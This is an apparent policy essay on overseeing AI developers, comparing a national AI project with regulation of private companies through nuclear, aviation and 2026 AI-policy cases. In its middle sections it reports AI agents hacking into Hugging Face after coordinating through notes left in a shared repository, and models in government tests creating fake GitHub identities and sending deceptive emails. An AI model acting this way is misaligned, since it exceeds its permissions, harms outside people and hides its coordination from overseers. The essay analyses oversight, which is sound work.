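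AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate that nuclear operators had. A catastrophe at one would probably bring severe restrictions on all of them, and would harm them much more directly too. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's control room without threatening its business. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods would learn exactly what OpenAI most wants to hide. Anthropic wouldn't let even METR publish such details about its own work.

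An AI version would therefore need permanent inspectors, with a long wait before any of them could work for a developer. They could still grade every company against the best practice they had seen and give each chief executive the full list of grades. METR already knows enough about how several companies work internally to start such a list, but it can't raise a company's insurance premiums or count on a regulator to shut down the lowest-graded company.

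## Can a government oversee companies better than its own project?

The nuclear industry's own inspectors made progress at the Peach Bottom plant only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut it down. Congress hasn't given any American agency that kind of authority over AI developers. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, without owning the company or taking over its compute. A government that can do this may not need its own project to keep control of AI.

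Officials overseeing an AI developer need the power to stop a model, information about what the developer is doing, the expertise to understand it, and independence from the people they are judging. A national project could improve the first three and still be worse supervised than private companies if officials were much less independent of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that with private companies each part works 80% of the time, and one failing doesn't make the others more likely to fail. All four then work together 41% of the time. If a national project raised the first three to 95% each but cut independence to 40%, the total would fall to 34%. The project would be better supervised than the companies only if independence stayed above about 48%.

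### What officials can see and understand

Companies are easier to oversee when a few of them own most of the chips. Five American firms held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government with access to their records could track most of it. If the other 29% came to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, it would be enough for almost 400 clusters of 15,000 chips, each big enough to train most of 2026's Claude models. The real number of possible clusters is lower because many of these chips are in China or belong to small owners, but inspecting only the five firms still wouldn't be enough.

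Chip records also don't show how a model behaves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. In early May, agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which they later used to share partly finished attacks and assign work. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times has since reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

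Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, says voluntary reports from companies have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and a better view of the models companies use internally.

Officials running a national project could read internal warnings themselves. But OpenAI's executives also had internal warnings and didn't act on them. Congress and the public would probably learn less than they do now. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track whose abilities outsiders can't see or measure. This prediction is speculative, and most of the paper is about the economics of AI companies, but Manhattan Project officials kept even the vice president uninformed.

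Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The government has some expertise of its own. OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules mentions classified intelligence and knowledge of how to defend against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A national project would bring the companies' engineers into government, but they would be developing models rather than inspecting them.

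Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can test frontier models without running a developer, but also that government testers can lose control of them. Nolan reports that during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It counted and disclosed the actions, which might have been harder for a government that had also built the models and promised they were safe.

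### Who judges, and who can stop

A state that runs its own project has to judge its own work. An official who reports a serious fault may delay a programme the president has promised and embarrass colleagues who approved it. Regulators of private companies have less to lose from finding a fault, but they may still favour the industry because they want its tax revenue, its weapons or a job at one of its firms.

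The head of a national project could stop a training run with one instruction, while a regulator might have to win a court case first. This is an advantage if the head of the project wants to stop. If the president wants to continue, someone outside the project needs the legal power to stop the run. The board described in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would have that power only if Congress granted it and the president accepted the board's decisions.

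### The June order and the two withdrawn models

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials and developers choose those partners together.

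The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered by the order. The director bases this decision on classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it also has an interest in using a model that is good at it. The order doesn't mention tests for loss of control or help with biological weapons.

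*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless treats the benchmark as the basis of a future mandatory system, because regulators need some way to measure when a model has become dangerous. The order rules out using its framework section to authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration would in any case have needed to cite an existing law or get a new one from Congress to create a permit system lawfully.

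Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* describes Fable 5 as a public model derived from Mythos 5, a far more capable model used for cybersecurity research. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

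Export controls give the government a lot of freedom because the 2018 law behind them exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. Just Security was probably right about what the June order could do, but the government used export controls to get much of the effect of a permit system.

After Anthropic, the government intervened at OpenAI too. At its request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion about licensing in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* while OpenAI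 was still waiting.

People with very different politics agree with him. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, and *What Should Be Done* (2026) comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. Its author predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary tests would become compulsory in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies made without clear rules.

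Commentators disagree more about whether the government had a good reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials weren't very frightened by the model and were mainly continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military uses of Claude. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress strongly criticises the administration but accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials could have been motivated by both fear of the model and the feud, and outsiders have little evidence for judging how much each mattered.

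### Rules the public can't read

The administration finished its framework around the start of August and reviewed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that officials had no plans to publish it. Public information about the framework comes mostly from anonymous sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition.

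The framework doesn't seem to cover models with public weights, which include the Chinese models Washington worries about most. This omission may also hurt smaller American developers if customers come to prefer models the government has approved. Those developers had no chance to object at the briefing, because only a handful of companies attended.

Companies reportedly have to submit models that are almost ready for launch. The government would review them in secure facilities and limit how much the company's staff can use them. This could reduce the danger from internal use during the review, but the review would probably come too late to catch an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

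Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know which companies were taking part and what the framework's legal basis was. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but officials still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

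In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the government's index. The framework itself is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

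The last record, a draft executive order from 24 May, is the only one the government cites on its legal authority. Nine days later, Trump signed the June order, which disclaims any power to license models. The government withheld the draft to protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice, but did not claim that releasing it would endanger national security.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and criminals could learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to hide what companies have to do or which law lets officials ask for it. Conner adds in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside knows whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute can't test those models. Conner also wrote the Center for American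 Progress analysis, so the two pieces aren't independent evidence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
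2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, didn't. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

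The accord's main practical effect so far has been to give companies a common description of good oversight, though some already had outside assessors working inside them. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. In his model, companies would also respond to better safety work by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing companies would instead speed up, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

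### Control without ownership

The government used three tools in four months, and none of them gave it ownership of a developer.

| | Voluntary framework | Export controls | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can examine | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days | No added access to models | No access for officials in the four layers |
| Who judges | The NSA director and other officials | The Commerce Department | The company, its auditor and its board |
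| Power to stop a release | None on paper | Yes | The company decides |
| What the public can see | Almost nothing | The effect on customers | The text, but not necessarily the audits |

Together these tools gave the administration considerable control over releases. It influenced when two leading companies could sell their best models and who could use them first. It didn't decide what the companies trained, how fast they worked or how many chips they used for safety. A national project would control all of that too, so the American arrangement is still far from state ownership. Control of releases may be enough for someone who mainly fears misuse by the public, but it does less to prevent developers from losing control of a model, which can happen before anyone tries to sell it.

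The threat of export controls also puts pressure on companies to comply with the voluntary framework. Two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its market, OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, and its managers almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic.

Accountability is the weakest part of this oversight. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats, or approving a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back its rival. It has no evidence that either has happened, but the public couldn't easily find out because the messages naming the trusted partners have been withheld. Discretion over access and approval could also help someone trying to seize power, although rival companies would still have their own models.

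Even so, the public found out about the June decisions quickly, because companies with customers couldn't hide them. Anthropic's users lost a product, and Altman complained online. If a national project held back a secret model for political reasons, nobody outside the project would notice. Companies can also sue, as Anthropic has over the supply-chain label, while employees of a classified project would risk prison if they described a dispute in public.

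Congress could make the present system more accountable without giving up the power to act quickly. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An emergency power that expired after 30 days unless a court or Congress renewed it would have covered the June restrictions, which lasted 19 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight so that people can see and question it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

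### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once had one agency both develop a dangerous technology and supervise its safety. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the nuclear bomb programme from the army. In 1954, Congress also gave the Commission the job of promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had excellent information and probably more nuclear expertise than anyone else in the world. It could refuse a licence or close a plant, but it lacked independence. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work as officials assumed. Critics concluded that an agency trying to build a new industry was reluctant to hear bad news about it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave civilian regulation to the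 new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A different agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promoting and developing nuclear power.

The June AI order has some of the same tension. It makes promoting "AI innovation and security" federal policy and mentions American "global AI dominance". The same officials who hope to win a race with China are judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. If the government bought shares in AI companies, as officials have reportedly discussed, it would profit from the models it approved.

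### Hanford and Mayak

The 1974 reform didn't cover the plants that made nuclear weapons, so the agency that ran them continued to judge their safety. The largest American plutonium site was Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors had been running since 1944. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, apparently to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. That was several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as escaped at Three Mile Island. People living downwind learned about it in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of old documents.

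In 1973 a waste tank at Hanford leaked about 115,000 gallons of radioactive liquid into the ground over roughly seven weeks. Workers recorded the falling level in the tank, but nobody acted on the readings. Direct access to information didn't help, because no one had both the job of looking for trouble and a reason to do it well.

Congress created an independent safety board for the nuclear weapons sites in 1988. Hanford's last plutonium reactor had stopped by then, and cleaning up the site will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The board's experts can inspect a site and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary has to answer, but they can't order a site to close.

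The Soviet Union had even less outside supervision. On 29 September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from the contaminated area over the next two years but didn't publicly admit the accident until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. Operators of similar tanks in other countries couldn't learn from the accident.

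American intelligence heard about the explosion at Mayak within a few years and also kept quiet. This is a reason to doubt that China would expose a dangerous American AI project, even though it would certainly be watching. A rival government may prefer to protect its sources or its own programme's reputation.

Self-supervision can work. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme designs its reactors, operates them and largely regulates their safety itself. By the Navy's account, it has never had a reactor accident in more than 70 years. The programme trains its staff strictly, and its director serves an eight-year term, which gives some protection from political pressure. But the Navy was using a fairly settled reactor design for a clear purpose, while an AI project would be trying to build something whose behaviour nobody could predict.

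### Private companies have hidden dangers too

Private ownership hasn't stopped operators from lying about safety. The Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. Its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government, and Japan set up a separate regulator. Japan's private plants and America's public weapons sites both had an overseer that wanted the industry to succeed.

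Boeing is a better comparison for competing AI companies, because it was hurrying to match a new Airbus plane when it developed the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's employees. A flaw in the plane's flight-control software led to a crash in October 2018. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346.

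The FAA had the information and the power to ground the 737 MAX, but it didn't use that power soon enough. China and several other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. Foreign regulators can similarly block an AI company from selling in their markets. They would have no such influence over a secret national project that sold nothing.

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of oversight fails. They also don't divide neatly into public and private. General Electric was running Hanford under a government contract when its operators released the iodine, and a national AI project would probably rely on contractors too. The cases are fairly good evidence that combining promotion with oversight is dangerous under either kind of ownership. Keeping promotion and oversight apart would be harder in a national project,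 because its overseers and developers would ultimately answer to the same president.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

Some differences make a secret AI project look worse than a secret nuclear one. Radiation spreads and is measurable. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had admitted the accident. A model that deceives its developers inside a closed data centre leaves nothing for a neighbouring country to measure. Companies' models also have more than a billion users who can find faults, though releasing a dangerous model to that many people to find its faults is risky.

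An AI regulator would also have more trouble finding expert staff than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. The American government had paid for the invention of nuclear technology and trained many of the first experts, so the NRC could start with staff from the old Atomic Energy Commission. An AI regulator would have to hire people away from companies that can pay far more. This is a reasonable argument for a national project, or at least for a much bigger government testing institute, because a regulator that can't understand a model has to believe what its developer says about it.

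Timing may be the biggest difference between overseeing the nuclear program and overseeing a national AI project. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission after 28 years, and the weapons sites got an outside board 45 years after construction began at Hanford. Most of the harm was slow and local enough that reform was still worthwhile afterwards. If a national AI project lost control of a system much more capable than people, there might be no later chance to add an independent overseer, so Congress would need to set one up before the project trained its first model.
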